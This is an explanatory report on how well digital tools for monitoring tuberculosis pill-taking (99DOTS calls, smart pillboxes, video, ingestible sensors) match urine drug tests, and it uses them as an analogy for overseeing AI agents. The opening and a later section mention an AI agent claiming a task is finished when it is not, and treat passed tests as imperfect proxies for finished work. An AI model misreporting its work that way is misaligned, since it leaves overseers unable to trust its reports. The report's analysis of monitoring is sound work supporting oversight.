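# What digital monitoring of tuberculosis treatment shows about overseeing AI agents through proxy signals

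## Background: tuberculosis treatment and oversight by proxy

Patients with tuberculosis take pills every day for months, often at home where no health worker can see them. Many treatment programmes monitor them with digital adherence technologies, which are phone-based or sensor-based tools that record signs of pill-taking. (Adherence means taking the prescribed doses; a person who misses doses is non-adherent.) The sign may be a phone call, a text message or the opening of a pillbox, and each of these can happen without anyone swallowing a pill. Researchers have measured how closely the records match actual pill-taking by comparing them with drug traces in patients' urine. People who supervise AI agents have a related difficulty, because an agent can report that it has finished a task when it has not.

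### Six months of pills

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease that mainly affects the lungs. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its latest figures that about 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025 and 1.13 million died (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Most forms are curable. About 90% of people who started treatment in 2024 for drug-susceptible disease, in which the standard drugs still work, had a successful outcome.

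For the standard course, WHO (2025) recommends two months of four drugs (isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol), then four months of isoniazid and rifampicin alone, with daily doses throughout. That comes to 182 doses over 26 weeks. A four-month course with a different set of drugs is now an option for people aged 12 and over, though WHO recommends it less strongly.

Treatment probably takes this long because of a small minority of the bacteria. Most respond fairly well to the drugs, but *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* also seems to produce a few cells that tolerate the drugs without being resistant to them, and these can regrow once treatment stops. *Origin and Dynamics of Mycobacterium tuberculosis Subpopulations That Predictably Generate Drug Tolerance* infers this from relapses. About 5% of patients relapse even after four to six months of treatment, and in most of them the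 bacteria are still susceptible to the drugs, which suggests that the relapses come from surviving cells rather than resistant mutants. Trials of shorter drug exposure are consistent with this. Among patients with fully susceptible disease, WHO reports relapse in 8.2% after regimens with two months of rifampicin and in 3.1% after regimens with six.

Tolerant bacteria also make progress hard to judge. Clinical signs and laboratory tests during treatment are poor predictors of a lasting cure, and relapse appears only after treatment ends. A programme that waited for outcomes would learn of a problem too late to correct it, but it can monitor whether patients take their doses.

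*The use of digital technologies in adherence to anti-tuberculosis treatment* (Fielding, Subbaraman and colleagues) lists four risks of missing doses: worse treatment outcomes, drug resistance, relapse, and a longer period in which the patient can infect others. The most useful figures on the size of the risk to the patient come from *A patient-level pooled analysis of treatment-shortening regimens for drug-susceptible pulmonary tuberculosis* (Imperial, Nahid and colleagues, 2018), which pooled three trials with 3,405 participants. On the six-month course, people who missed at least a tenth of their doses had 5.9 times the hazard of an unfavourable outcome (the rate at which such outcomes occur over time) compared with people who missed none. For people who missed some doses but fewer than a tenth, the hazard was 2.4 times that of people who missed none. A tenth of a 182-dose course is about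 18 pill-taking days.

These are associations, because the trials randomized only the drugs, and people who missed doses may have differed in other ways that worsened their outcomes. Imperial and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, including HIV infection and body mass, and missed doses remained the strongest risk factor they found during treatment.

The link between adherence and drug resistance is less simple. *Temporal Factors and Missed Doses of Tuberculosis Treatment* cites an earlier estimate that each month of adherence below 80% raises the hazard of acquired resistance by 17%. A patient who takes very few pills may face less of this risk, because bacteria with little exposure to a drug are under little pressure to develop resistance. The paper notes that the older studies conflict in places, and suggests that coarse measurement of who took which doses, and when, may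 be part of the reason.

### Watching each dose

The first answer to missed doses was directly observed therapy, in which a health worker, a community volunteer or a relative watches the patient swallow each dose. The idea came out of studies in Hong Kong and India in the 1950s and 1960s, and it became global policy in the 1990s. *Epidemiology of tuberculosis in WHO European Region and public health response* reports that in 1991 the World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, set a target of successful treatment for 85% of detected infectious cases, that WHO declared tuberculosis a global emergency in 1993, and that from 1995 the recommended strategy was called DOTS, for "directly observed treatment, short-course". According to Fielding and colleagues, a key reason for including observation was worry that missed doses would breed resistant strains.

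Observation was only one element of DOTS, which also called for government commitment, microscopy to find infectious cases, a steady supply of drugs, and monitoring of results. Treatment success improved under DOTS, but because these elements were introduced together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from observation.

The burden of observation on patients is easier to establish. Patients who had to come to a clinic spent money on fares, lost wages and sometimes lost their jobs, and frequent visits could reveal an illness they wanted to keep private. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* adds that fear of all this may keep some people from finishing treatment or getting tested. In a national survey in the Philippines, *Expansion of social protection is necessary towards zero catastrophic costs*, patients with drug-susceptible disease lost an average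 of 42 hours to observation in urban areas and 54 hours in rural ones. The spread was wide enough that some must have lost far more. One working patient interviewed for *Patient-perceived treatment burden of tuberculosis treatment* described losing two hours a day, a quarter of the time available for work.

Observation also cost health services more. *Patients' Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of Tuberculosis Treatment in DOTS and Non-DOTS Facilities* compared clinics in Rio de Janeiro and estimated that a six-month course cost the health system US$726 per patient with observation and US$189 without. Among observed patients, 79% completed treatment, compared with 71% of those who took their pills unsupervised. With only 218 patients interviewed, the difference in completion could easily be due to chance.

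Larger bodies of evidence have not settled whether observing patients improves outcomes. In the review behind WHO's *Care and support interventions for all people with TB*, observed patients had higher rates of treatment success than unsupervised ones but slightly more relapses, and the expert panel found no consistent advantage either way. Observation did benefit people who also had HIV, but that finding rests on cohort studies, many from before or shortly after modern HIV treatment was introduced. WHO has since replaced the term "directly observed treatment" with "treatment support", to stress help without coercion.

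Direct observation also takes the same staff time for a patient who would never miss a dose as for one who is about to give up. Digital tools were meant to let patients take their pills at home while staff spent their visits on people whose records showed gaps. WHO first endorsed such tools, conditionally, in 2017, and by 2020 India's public programme had extended one phone-based system to more than 200,000 people. In its guidelines on tuberculosis with other illnesses, WHO (2025) still says only that programmes "may" offer digital medication monitors, and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. It also regards the tools as a way for patients and health workers to communicate better, and warns against using them to replace other kinds of support.

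### Proxies, direct checks and flags

A proxy is a cheap signal that an overseer records instead of the thing they want to know, such as a phone call after a dose. A direct check is a more expensive test of the thing itself, such as a urine test for traces of the drug. Watching a patient swallow every dose is close to a direct check, and its expense is much of the reason programmes looked for a proxy.

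A flag is a record marked "not done" that needs a response. If no call arrives for several days, for example, a health worker may telephone the patient or visit the home. Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) point out in *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* that a patient can call the number without taking the pill, or take the pill without calling. In the first case the record hides a patient who needs help, and in the second it leads a health worker to check on someone who is doing fine.

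An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent asked to repair a faulty program might search the files, edit some of them, run the program's tests and finish with a message that the fault is gone. That message is a completion claim. The person in charge reads the claim, or sees that the tests passed, more often than they examine the finished work, because a thorough examination can take up much of the time that delegation saved. The claim and the passed tests are both proxies. Running the repaired program on the case that used to fail is a direct check. A failed test, or a message that part of the job remains, is a flag.

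### Four measures of error

Suppose 100 people were each due to take a pill yesterday, and a direct check shows who took it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Recorded as taken | Recorded as not taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the dose | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Missed the dose | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Two of the measures are calculated across the rows, which group doses by whether people took them. Sensitivity is the share of taken doses that the record shows as taken, which is 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of missed doses that the record shows as missed, which is 15 of 20, also 75%.

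The other two measures are calculated down the columns, starting from the record, which is all a health worker normally has. The positive predictive value is the share of "taken" records that are right, which is 60 of 65, or 92%. The negative predictive value is the share of "not taken" records that are right, which is only 15 of 35, or 43%. If a health worker phoned about each of those 35 records, 20 of the calls would go to people who had taken their pill.

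The flags do badly even though the proxy is equally good at recognising taken and missed doses. Takers outnumber missers four to one, so a 25% error rate among takers produces more false flags than a 75% success rate among missers produces true ones. If *p* is the share of people who took the dose, then:

share of flags that are right = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

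If 96 of the 100 people take their pill instead, and the proxy stays the same, the record would miss 24 of those doses and correctly flag 3 of the 4 people who skipped. Only 3 of the 27 flags, or 11%, would be right. So a flag is less likely to be right when more patients take their pills, even if the technology doesn't change. The share of correct flags measured in one clinic therefore doesn't carry over to a clinic where patients miss more or fewer doses.

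Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts doses or persons. Zary and colleagues define each measure both ways, and the two results can differ a great deal. Some pillbox studies classed a person as adherent only if the box had recorded every dose. If a box logged 95% of the daily doses a patient took, with errors independent from day to day, it would produce a perfect 30-day record for only about 21% of the patients who took every pill. Its sensitivity would therefore be 95% per dose but about 21% per person.

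All of these measures depend on which result counts as "positive". In this report, a positive result indicates that the patient took the dose or the agent completed the task. Papers on monitoring AI systems often use the opposite convention, in which a positive is a failure or misconduct that the monitor has caught. Sensitivity in those papers is specificity here, and their "false positive", an alarm about completed work, is a false negative here. A monitor that catches 75% of failed tasks therefore has a specificity of 75%, which does not measure how often it raises an alarm about completed tasks.

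## What the devices record and what the direct checks detect

Proxies and direct checks both have gaps. Each device logs a single event close to pill-taking, and whoever reads the record infers from it that the patient took the pill.

| Device | Event that enters the record | Step that nobody observes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99DOTS | A call to a number hidden under the sleeve | Swallowing the pill | A phone and a signal at the time of the call |
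| Medication label | A text message containing a code | Swallowing the pill | A phone and a signal at the time of the text |
| Smart pillbox | An opening of the box | Taking out the pill and swallowing it | The box close at hand, a working battery, and occasional network coverage if it sends data remotely |
| Video | A clip of the patient taking the pill | What happens after the mouth closes | A smartphone, an internet connection and someone to watch |
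| Ingestible sensor | A signal from a sensor in the stomach | Swallowing the drugs, if the sensor is on a separate tablet | Special tablets and a receiver worn on the skin |

### Calls and text messages

With 99DOTS, the blister pack comes in a paper envelope. When the patient pushes out a dose, a perforated flap breaks and uncovers a phone number to call. A computer registers the call, and health workers can see it remotely in the patient's dosing record (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy*). The call is free, and the system logs a day's dose as taken if the patient calls once that day. Because the number stays hidden until a pill comes out, a call is some evidence that the patient opened the pack, but no evidence that they swallowed the pill.

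Medication labels work in much the same way, except that the patient texts a code. Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity*, analysed records from trials of labels and pillboxes in five countries. Patients without a phone could use a pillbox instead of labels, or register the number of the person supporting their treatment. In the second case, the record could also depend on that person.

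Staff in these trials saw each patient's doses on a calendar. A day with a text or a box opening appeared in dark green, and a day with neither turned light red after midnight. A health worker could then contact the patient and, if the patient said they had taken the pill, enter a manual dose, which appeared in light green. If the patient said they had missed it, the day turned dark red.

A light red square could mean that the patient had skipped the pill, forgotten to send the text, or sent a text that never arrived. The label system could not resend lost texts, so poor reception left a permanent gap unless someone filled it in by hand.

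### Pillboxes

*Acceptability of a Digital Adherence Tool Among Patients With Tuberculosis* (Mtenga, Maro and colleagues, 2024) describes the evriMED1000, a smart pillbox with a SIM card and a chip that stores the date and time of every opening. The box transmits each opening as it happens. Once a day it also sends a "heartbeat" with its battery level, its signal quality and any openings not yet transmitted, so the full record can still arrive after a few days without coverage. In the five-country trials, openings that arrived late overwrote doses that staff had entered manually in the meantime.

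Staff see a gap in the record until the data arrive. Mtenga and colleagues surveyed 100 patients in Tanzania after treatment, and 30 reported network problems. Delayed signals also led to reports of poor adherence for some patients and reminders about pills they had already taken.

The delay also matters when reading pillbox studies. Alacapa and colleagues extracted their data three weeks after the last dose day they analyzed, which gave stored records of openings time to arrive. A researcher using such data has a fuller record than the health worker had when deciding that week whether to phone the patient.

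The monitor in a large Chinese trial logged only openings that lasted longer than two seconds, according to *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2023). That would exclude a brief knock to the lid, and perhaps also an opening by a very quick patient. Doctors could view the past month's openings on a computer when the patient came to the clinic.

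The Chinese monitor also recorded a daily output to show that it was working. Liu and colleagues counted a dose as missed if the box was not opened that day, but they excluded days when this output was absent. This let them distinguish an unopened box from a broken one, which is impossible with a missing text message. They also excluded days when patients reported not using the monitor because of travel or a hospital stay. This exclusion is more debatable because it relies on the patient's word. If people miss more pills when they travel, excluding those days makes adherence look better than it was.

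None of these boxes records what is taken out of it. Some of the Tanzanian patients who also had HIV liked the box because it had room for their other medicines. Opening the lid to take one of those medicines would create the same entry as opening it to take a tuberculosis pill.

### Video and ingestible sensors

Video comes closest to the older practice of watching patients in person. With either method, a patient can hold a pill in the mouth and discard it later. In-person observation can also miss some doses, such as those on weekends, when staff may not be there.

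A clip is of little use until somebody watches it. In the University of Georgia's *Artificial intelligence could reduce barriers to TB care*, a researcher describes the work as "boring and monotonous", and it becomes the lowest priority when a clinic is short of staff. Software could take over some of the viewing. *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence* reports a first attempt with 861 clips from Uganda, of which only 497 were good enough to train a model. Because the other 42% were discarded, a clinic could not use the model's accuracy on clear clips to judge how it would handle the poor ones that patients will keep sending.

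With an ingestible sensor, the recorded event takes place in the stomach. Belknap, Weis and colleagues tested an early version with 30 patients in *Feasibility of an Ingestible Sensor-Based System for Monitoring Adherence to Tuberculosis Therapy* (2013). Stomach fluid activates the sensor, a square one millimetre across, which then transmits its own code through the body's tissues for about seven minutes. A receiver connected to electrodes on the skin picks up the code. The system recorded a dose once it had received the same code at least ten times.

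Patients swallowed 1,080 sensors while staff watched, and the system detected 1,026 of them, or 95%. Incorrectly inserted memory cards caused 34 of the 54 failures. Three signals matched no sensor the patient had swallowed, though the receiver picked up each one 13 to 15 times. Belknap and colleagues suggest requiring more repetitions before counting a signal, which they expect to have little effect on detection. But the receiver picked up the weakest genuine signal only 11 times, so a threshold high enough to exclude the false signals would have missed at least one real one.

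The sensors in this study were attached to inert tablets that patients took alongside their drugs. The system detected only the inert tablets, and observers confirmed that patients had swallowed the drugs too. For home use, a manufacturer would have to combine the sensor with the medicine itself. Three patients developed mild rashes under the electrodes.

Zary and colleagues distinguish between a device's technical performance and its performance in detecting behaviour. Technical performance is how well the device detects doses that people are known to have taken, usually under controlled conditions. Performance in detecting behaviour is how well it identifies adherence during ordinary treatment. Belknap and colleagues measured technical performance. A patient at home who leaves the receiver off has no record, however well the sensor works.

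### The urine test for isoniazid

Researchers in India checked 99DOTS records by testing urine for isoniazid, a drug that patients take throughout the standard six-month course. They used a commercial kit called IsoScreen, which needs no laboratory. The tester injects urine into a tube of reagents, mixes it and waits five to ten minutes. The reagents break open a ring in the isoniazid molecule and in the products the body makes from it. *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device* explains that barbituric acid then attaches to the broken ring and forms a coloured compound.

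The colour roughly indicates when the patient last took the drug. Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, interpret blue or purple as a dose within the past 24 hours and green as a dose 24 to 48 hours earlier. Yellow means the colour did not change, which suggests no dose for at least 48 to 72 hours.

These time limits are approximate. Thomas and colleagues treat the test as reliable from 6 to 48 hours after a dose, and as variable in the first 6 hours and between 48 and 72 hours. Validation studies suggest that it starts to miss doses before 48 hours. *Understanding Nonadherence to Tuberculosis Medications in India Using Urine Drug Metabolite Testing* reports that about 100% of patients still test positive at 24 hours, 83% at 48 hours and 11% at 72 hours. *Adherence with isoniazid for prevention of tuberculosis among HIV-infected adults*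 reports slightly lower figures, 76% at 48 hours and 6% at 72 hours.

Subbaraman and colleagues estimate that just under 12% of people who have taken nothing for 72 hours still test positive and so would pass as adherent. These false positives also affect the proxy's measured accuracy. If 100 people who had taken nothing for three days made no calls, 99DOTS would correctly flag all of them, but a comparison with urine tests would count about 12 of those flags as mistakes. The urine test rarely misses a recent dose, because more than 99% of people who took one in the past day test positive.

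A larger limitation of the urine test is that one recent dose is enough for a positive result. If a patient missed a tenth of all doses, at random and independently from day to day, both of the last two doses would have been missed at only about one visit in a hundred, so the test would nearly always be positive. Yet Imperial and colleagues found a much higher risk of a bad outcome at that level of missed doses. The test is good at finding people who have stopped taking their pills for several days, but it usually misses those who skip one now and then.

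Counting green results as a warning, as well as yellow ones, makes the test stricter. Subbaraman and colleagues tested 650 patients, of whom 77 had yellow results and 39 had green. They counted only yellow results in their main analysis because a green result is somewhat more likely to misclassify someone who took a pill within the past day.

People also have to judge the colour, and they do not always agree. Subbaraman and colleagues had field researchers bring the samples back to a laboratory or clinic, where the researcher and a technician agreed on each result. *Medication nonadherence and associated factors in patients with tuberculosis* reports a similar precaution in South Sudan, where all the samples were analysed at one health facility.

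The test detects only isoniazid, but treatment involves up to four drugs. India's programme combines them in a single tablet, so a patient who has taken isoniazid has normally taken the others too. *Adherence to Tuberculosis Therapy among Patients Receiving Home-Based Directly Observed Treatment* relies on the same inference in Tanzania. The inference fails where patients receive the drugs separately, because they can take some and skip others. Belknap and colleagues consider this pattern especially worrying because it raises the risk of drug resistance.

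Subbaraman and colleagues paid about US$10 for each kit, which is expensive for a test that a programme might want to repeat every few weeks. The chemistry is simple and decades old, and by a 1997 estimate the reagents would cost about 10 US cents per test in today's money. Laboratories in countries with many patients might therefore be able to run the test for far less.

### Rifampicin and pill counts

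Rifampicin, another of the standard drugs, can turn urine reddish-orange, but looking for the colour is an unreliable way to check whether a patient has taken it. *Adjunctive rifampicin to reduce early mortality from Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia (ARREST)*, the protocol of a trial on a different infection, discusses the colour because it might reveal which patients were receiving the drug rather than a placebo. The effect varies between people and in the same person over time. It can be so slight that the urine looks like ordinary concentrated urine, and in many patients it fades as treatment goes on.

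A laboratory can test for rifampicin directly. In the Indian study *Tuberculosis Monitoring Encouragement Adherence Drive (TMEAD)*, researchers collected urine from patients who said they had taken their tablets in the past 24 hours. In the third round, 36 of the 44 processed samples tested positive for rifampicin. The result alone doesn't show whether the other eight patients misreported their doses or the test missed the drug.

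The amount of rifampicin in the body also differs between people on the same treatment. *Simplified urine-based method to detect rifampin underexposure in adults with tuberculosis* describes a test that measures rifampicin in urine to find patients who have too little of it in their blood. A patient who takes every pill may still have a low reading, so a low reading doesn't show that the patient has missed doses.

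Pill counts require no chemical test. A health worker compares the number of pills left in the pack with the number that would remain if the patient had taken every dose since the last refill. This covers weeks of treatment, compared with two or three days for a urine test. But a count shows only that pills have left the pack, and patients who want to hide missed doses can throw the pills away. Counting carefully also takes time that busy clinics may not have.

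Subbaraman and colleagues tried a quicker version in which researchers looked at the packs and judged whether they held too many pills, too few, or about the right number. Too many suggested skipped doses, and too few suggested the patient was late collecting a refill. This check identified only 16 of the 77 people whose urine showed no isoniazid. An exact count might identify more of them.

The weakness of pill counts matters especially for pillboxes, because the studies that Zary and colleagues reviewed often used counts to check them. A patient who opens the box each day and discards the pill will produce a perfect record and a perfect count, so agreement between the two can overstate how well the box tracks pill-taking. A urine test can detect that this patient is not taking the pills, which makes it the stronger check on a proxy even though it covers such a short period.

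### Unannounced visits

A single pill can produce a positive urine test for a day or two, so a patient who expected a visit could pass by taking one the day before. Thomas and colleagues therefore visited patients at home unannounced, on days chosen by a random number generator. They enrolled people at 16 clinics in three Indian cities, obtained consent for a future visit, and waited at least three weeks before visiting so that any extra effort prompted by enrolment could wear off.

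It is unclear how much it matters that the tests are unannounced. *Adherence with isoniazid for prevention of tuberculosis among HIV-infected adults* cites a study in which urine tests at random times between appointments gave similar results to tests at appointments. If that holds elsewhere, clinics could test patients when they come for refills and save the cost of home visits. Subbaraman and colleagues list this among the questions that still need research. Unannounced visits are still the safer way to evaluate a proxy, because they don't depend on patients behaving the same way when they expect a test.

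Thomas and colleagues also had to match the phone record to the period that the urine test covers. They classed a patient as adherent according to 99DOTS if the record showed at least one dose between 6 and 48 hours before the visit, and as non-adherent if the last recorded dose was more than 72 hours old. They excluded patients whose only recent recorded doses fell in the periods when the test gives variable results, which removed 8% of the test results. The comparison therefore shows whether the record and the urine test agree that a patient took any dose in the past two days, but not whether each recorded dose is accurate.

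Each patient received one successful visit. The visits were spread over the whole course of treatment, so together they give a fair estimate of how many patients were taking their pills at any given time. They show much less about any one patient, who may have tested negative after missing pills for a single week in six months, or tested positive and stopped taking them the next day.

The visits also missed people. Of 832 eligible patients, 53 declined to take part, and researchers could not enrol another 31 because a relative collected their pills. A further 98 enrolled, but researchers could not complete a visit after three attempts. These groups made up 22% of eligible patients, and Thomas and colleagues think those who took part may have been more committed to their treatment. The missing patients probably have a modest effect on the overall figure. About 12% of the patients tested had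 no detectable isoniazid, and if the rate among the missing patients were twice as high, the figure for everyone would rise to about 14%. Their absence matters more to a programme that wants to find patients in trouble, since those who are never at home may be among them.

### Urine tests by photograph

Repeated testing would overcome the limits of a single visit, but sending staff to every home each week would take as much work as observing the doses. A trial in Argentina had patients test themselves instead. Under its protocol, *Mobile Tuberculosis Treatment Support Tools to Increase Treatment Success*, an app prompts them on one or two random days a week to test their urine with a paper strip and upload a photograph.

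*Evaluating a biochemical TB medication adherence test* (Lee, Chen Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,655 of these photographs. Each test had two strips. One turned blue-purple if the urine contained traces of isoniazid, and the other, a control, changed colour if enough urine had soaked in for the test to work. Half of the photographs showed a positive result and 22% a negative one. In 27%, the control had not changed colour, so the test had failed. Only seven photographs were impossible to classify.

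About 41% of the photographs had some fault, such as blur or poor light, but most were still readable. Failed tests were a bigger problem, because staff had to follow up on them just as they did on negative ones. Failed and negative tests together made up about half of all the photographs, and more than half of these were failures, which gave no information about whether the patient had taken the drug. Some results were hard to interpret. In 12% of the photographs, colour appeared only at the top of the test strip, probably because dye had seeped across from the control. Nicotine may also produce a blue-green tint.

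Patients sent an average of about nine photographs each, while weekly requests over a six-month course would total about 26. A missing photograph is as ambiguous as a missing text message, because the patient may have skipped the pill or only the test. The test is chemical, but nobody at the clinic sees whose urine is on the strip.

The designers printed a barcode and a positioning mark on each test so that software could eventually read the result. During the trial, treatment supporters looked at the photographs themselves, and Lee and colleagues propose automated reading as an improvement.

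## How far the records diverge from the pills taken

Thomas and colleagues obtained both a phone record and a urine result for 597 patients in India. The table uses the counts Zary and colleagues give for the study. It includes only calls patients made themselves, not doses that health workers entered.

| | Called | Did not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid in urine | 368 | 157 | 525 |
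| No isoniazid in urine | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| Total | 396 | 201 | 597 |

The columns show whether patients had called in the two or three days before the home visit.

Of the 525 patients with the drug in their urine, 368 had called, so sensitivity was 70%. Of the 72 without it, 44 had not called, so specificity was 61%. The other 28 had called even though the test found no drug. The specificity estimate is less certain because it comes from only 72 people. Its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 72%, compared with 66% to 74% for sensitivity.

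A health worker looking at the record would see 201 patients who had stopped calling, but only 44 of them (22%) had no isoniazid in their urine. (Thomas and colleagues give 21%, probably because of rounding.) If the health worker contacted all 201, about four in five contacts would go to people who had recently taken their pills, and the health worker would still miss 28 of the 72 people without the drug in their urine.

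The 99DOTS record is still better than chance at identifying patients who haven't taken their pills. Of the 201 patients it flagged, 44 had no isoniazid in their urine. About 12% of all the patients had none, so 201 picked at random would include about 24 of them. A logged call is also mildly reassuring, since 7% of callers had none.

Errors in the urine test don't explain why so many flags were wrong. The test misses just under 12% of people who have taken nothing for three days, which suggests that about ten of the 525 people who tested positive had taken nothing in that time. Even if all ten had stopped calling, only 54 of the 201 flags (27%) would have been right.

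The 157 patients who tested positive without calling had each taken at least one pill they did not report. Some may still have skipped other doses, because one recent dose is enough for a positive result. So a health worker who phoned them might sometimes have found a real problem, though a less urgent one than several days without treatment.

The share of flags that were right also differed between groups of patients. Among 287 patients who also had HIV, 83% had isoniazid in their urine and 28% of flags were right. Among 310 patients without HIV, 93% had the drug in their urine and 12% of flags were right. Most of this gap comes from the difference in adherence. If 99DOTS had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 61% in both groups, the formula for the share of right flags would give 29% and 13%, each about one percentage point above what Thomas and colleagues observed. The patients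 with HIV all came from Chennai and Vellore and the others from Mumbai, so the difference in adherence may be due as much to the cities as to HIV.

### Why accuracy misleads

99DOTS classified 412 of 597 patients correctly, an accuracy of 69%. Someone who ignored the phone records and assumed that every patient was adherent would have been right about 525 of them, or 88%, but would have found none of the patients who needed help.

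This happens because accuracy is an average weighted by the size of each group. If *p* is the share of people who took their pills, then:

accuracy = sensitivity × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)

About seven patients had the drug in their urine for every one who did not, so sensitivity counted about seven times as much as specificity towards overall accuracy. A proxy can therefore have high overall accuracy even if it fails with the small group that the programme is trying to find.

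Assuming that everyone had taken their pills produces 72 errors, one for each person who had not. Using the phone record instead corrects 44 of these errors but adds 157 by flagging people who had taken their pills. A proxy is more accurate than this assumption only if more than half of its flags are right. With the sensitivity and specificity that Thomas and colleagues measured, this would require fewer than about 67% of patients to be taking their pills.

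This doesn't mean a programme should stop looking for missed doses. Accuracy gives equal weight to an unnecessary phone call and an overlooked patient, which few health workers would do.

Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, gives both groups equal weight whatever their size:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

99DOTS scores 0.70 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.31, and assuming that everyone is adherent scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A perfect proxy scores 1, and a negative score means that the proxy flags adherent people more often than non-adherent ones.

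The index is also the difference between two flagging rates. 99DOTS flagged 61% of the people without isoniazid in their urine and 30% of the people with it, a gap of 31 percentage points. A coin toss would flag about half of each group and score zero. The estimate of 0.31 is rough because the smaller group had only 72 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.43.

Two proxies with the same Youden's index can create very different amounts of work, because one may flag far more people than the other. The index also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although a programme may have good reason to care more about one of them.

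### How many days without a call

Any rule for reading the phone record has to set how many days without a call count as a warning. Subbaraman and colleagues analysed the same patients as Thomas and colleagues but used a different rule, flagging anyone who had missed calls on at least two of the three days ending with the day of the visit. This gave a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 70%, roughly the reverse of the earlier result, with the same Youden's index of 0.31. The new rule found a larger share of the people who were not taking their pills but wrongly flagged more of those who were.

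Subbaraman and colleagues also report how many patients had missed calls on none, one, two or all three of the days, so readers can work out the results for other cut-offs. The table covers 608 patients, 67 of whom had no isoniazid in their urine.

| Days without a call that trigger a flag | People flagged | Flags that are right | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
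| At least one of three | 470 | 12% | 24% | 87% | 0.10 |
| At least two of three | 259 | 18% | 61% | 70% | 0.31 |
| All three | 191 | 19% | 72% | 55% | 0.27 |

Flagging people after a single day without a call would find 58 of the 67 but flag more than three quarters of all patients. Only 12% of those flags would be right, hardly better than the 11% expected from picking patients at random. Waiting for three days without a call would more than halve the number of flags but miss 30 of the 67. Even then, four in five of those flagged would have isoniazid in their urine.

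Patients who had missed one day's call were no more likely to have no isoniazid in their urine than those who had called every day (5% compared with 7%). A single missed call was therefore no sign of a longer interruption. These patients may still have skipped that day's pill, because the urine test usually can't detect one missed dose.

Subbaraman and colleagues found that a phone record covering two weeks of calls predicted the urine result no better than one covering three days.

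### Asking patients and looking at their pills

During the home visits, researchers also tried three simple alternatives to the phone record. They asked patients how many doses they had missed in the past four days, asked when they had last missed one, and looked at the packs to judge whether the number of pills left seemed right.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | People flagged | Flags that are right |
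|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (none on at least two of three days) | 61% | 70% | 0.31 | 259 of 608 | 18% |
| When the patient last missed a dose | 78% | 52% | 0.30 | 167 of 650 | 24% |
| Doses missed in the past four days | 97% | 23% | 0.20 | 36 of 650 | 50% |
| A look at the remaining pills | 89% | 21% | 0.10 | 80 of 650 | 20% |

The question about the last missed dose separated the two groups about as well as the phone record did. Subbaraman and colleagues offered answers ranging from "never" to more than three months ago, and flagged everyone who gave an answer other than "never". The question identified a smaller share of the people without isoniazid than the phone record did, but it also flagged far fewer people who had taken their pills.

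When patients said they had missed a dose was also informative. Of the 47 who said it was within the past week, 19 (40%) had no isoniazid in their urine. The share was 20% among those who said it was between two weeks and three months ago, and 8% among those who said they had never missed one. A patient who admits to an old lapse is therefore more likely to be missing pills now than one who reports never missing a dose.

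The question about the past four days covers almost the same period as the urine test, but it missed most of the patients who had no isoniazid in their urine. Of those 77 people, 59 said they had not missed a dose, perhaps because a lapse this week is harder to admit than an older one. Only 36 patients admitted to missing a dose, but half of them had no isoniazid in their urine, which made an admission more reliable than a flag from any other measure. A health worker could reasonably act on an admission but should not be much reassured when a patient reports no missed doses.

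Combining the measures added little. Flagging anyone who gave a worrying answer to either question raised specificity from 52% to 55%, and also flagging anyone with a suspicious pill count raised it to 58%. Each step also flagged more people who had taken their pills, so Youden's index stayed at about 0.3. Alone or together, these measures missed at least 30% of the people without isoniazid.

A patient following the standard course would have to make 182 calls to complete the phone record, yet that record is no better at identifying people who have stopped taking their pills than the answer to one question, which takes a few seconds. This doesn't establish that the question could replace the phone system. Researchers asked it during a surprise visit, and patients may answer differently when the person asking is responsible for their care. Someone also has to meet or phone the patient to ask,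 whereas a call record arrives every day without any work by the staff.

### Results for other devices

Zary and colleagues searched for every study that compared a digital tool for tuberculosis treatment with another measure of adherence, and found 13 among 5,692 records. They did not calculate an average for each device because the studies were few and their methods differed too much. The table gives the main results. The "non-adherent cases" column gives the number of people, doses or videos from which each specificity was calculated.

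| Device and setting | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Non-adherent cases | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99DOTS, India, 597 people | Isoniazid in urine | 70% | 61% | 72 people | 22% |
| 99DOTS, Tanzania, 197 people | Isoniazid in urine | 77% | 61% | 18 people | 21% |
| 99DOTS, Philippines, 103 people | Isoniazid in urine | 94% | 0% | 2 people | 0% |
| Pillbox, Tanzania, 37 people, all doses recorded | Pill count | 25% | 69% | 13 people | 33% |
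| Pillbox, the same 37 people, at least 95% of doses recorded | Pill count | 79% | 15% | 13 people | 29% |
| Pillbox, Indonesia, 30 people, all doses recorded | Pill count | 75% | 80% | 10 people | 62% |
| Pillbox, South Africa, 21 hospital inpatients | Pill count | 99% | 100% | 3 doses | 33% |
| Pillbox, China, 319 people | Urine colour from rifampicin | 100% | 95% | 110 people | 99% |
| Pillbox, weekly preventive treatment, 665 people in four countries | Pill count | 93% | 100% | 128 people | 76% |
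| Ingestible sensor, United States, two studies | Direct observation | 95% or more | Not measurable | None | Not measurable |
| Software judging dose videos, Uganda | People judging the same videos | 95% | 55% | 92 videos | 69% |
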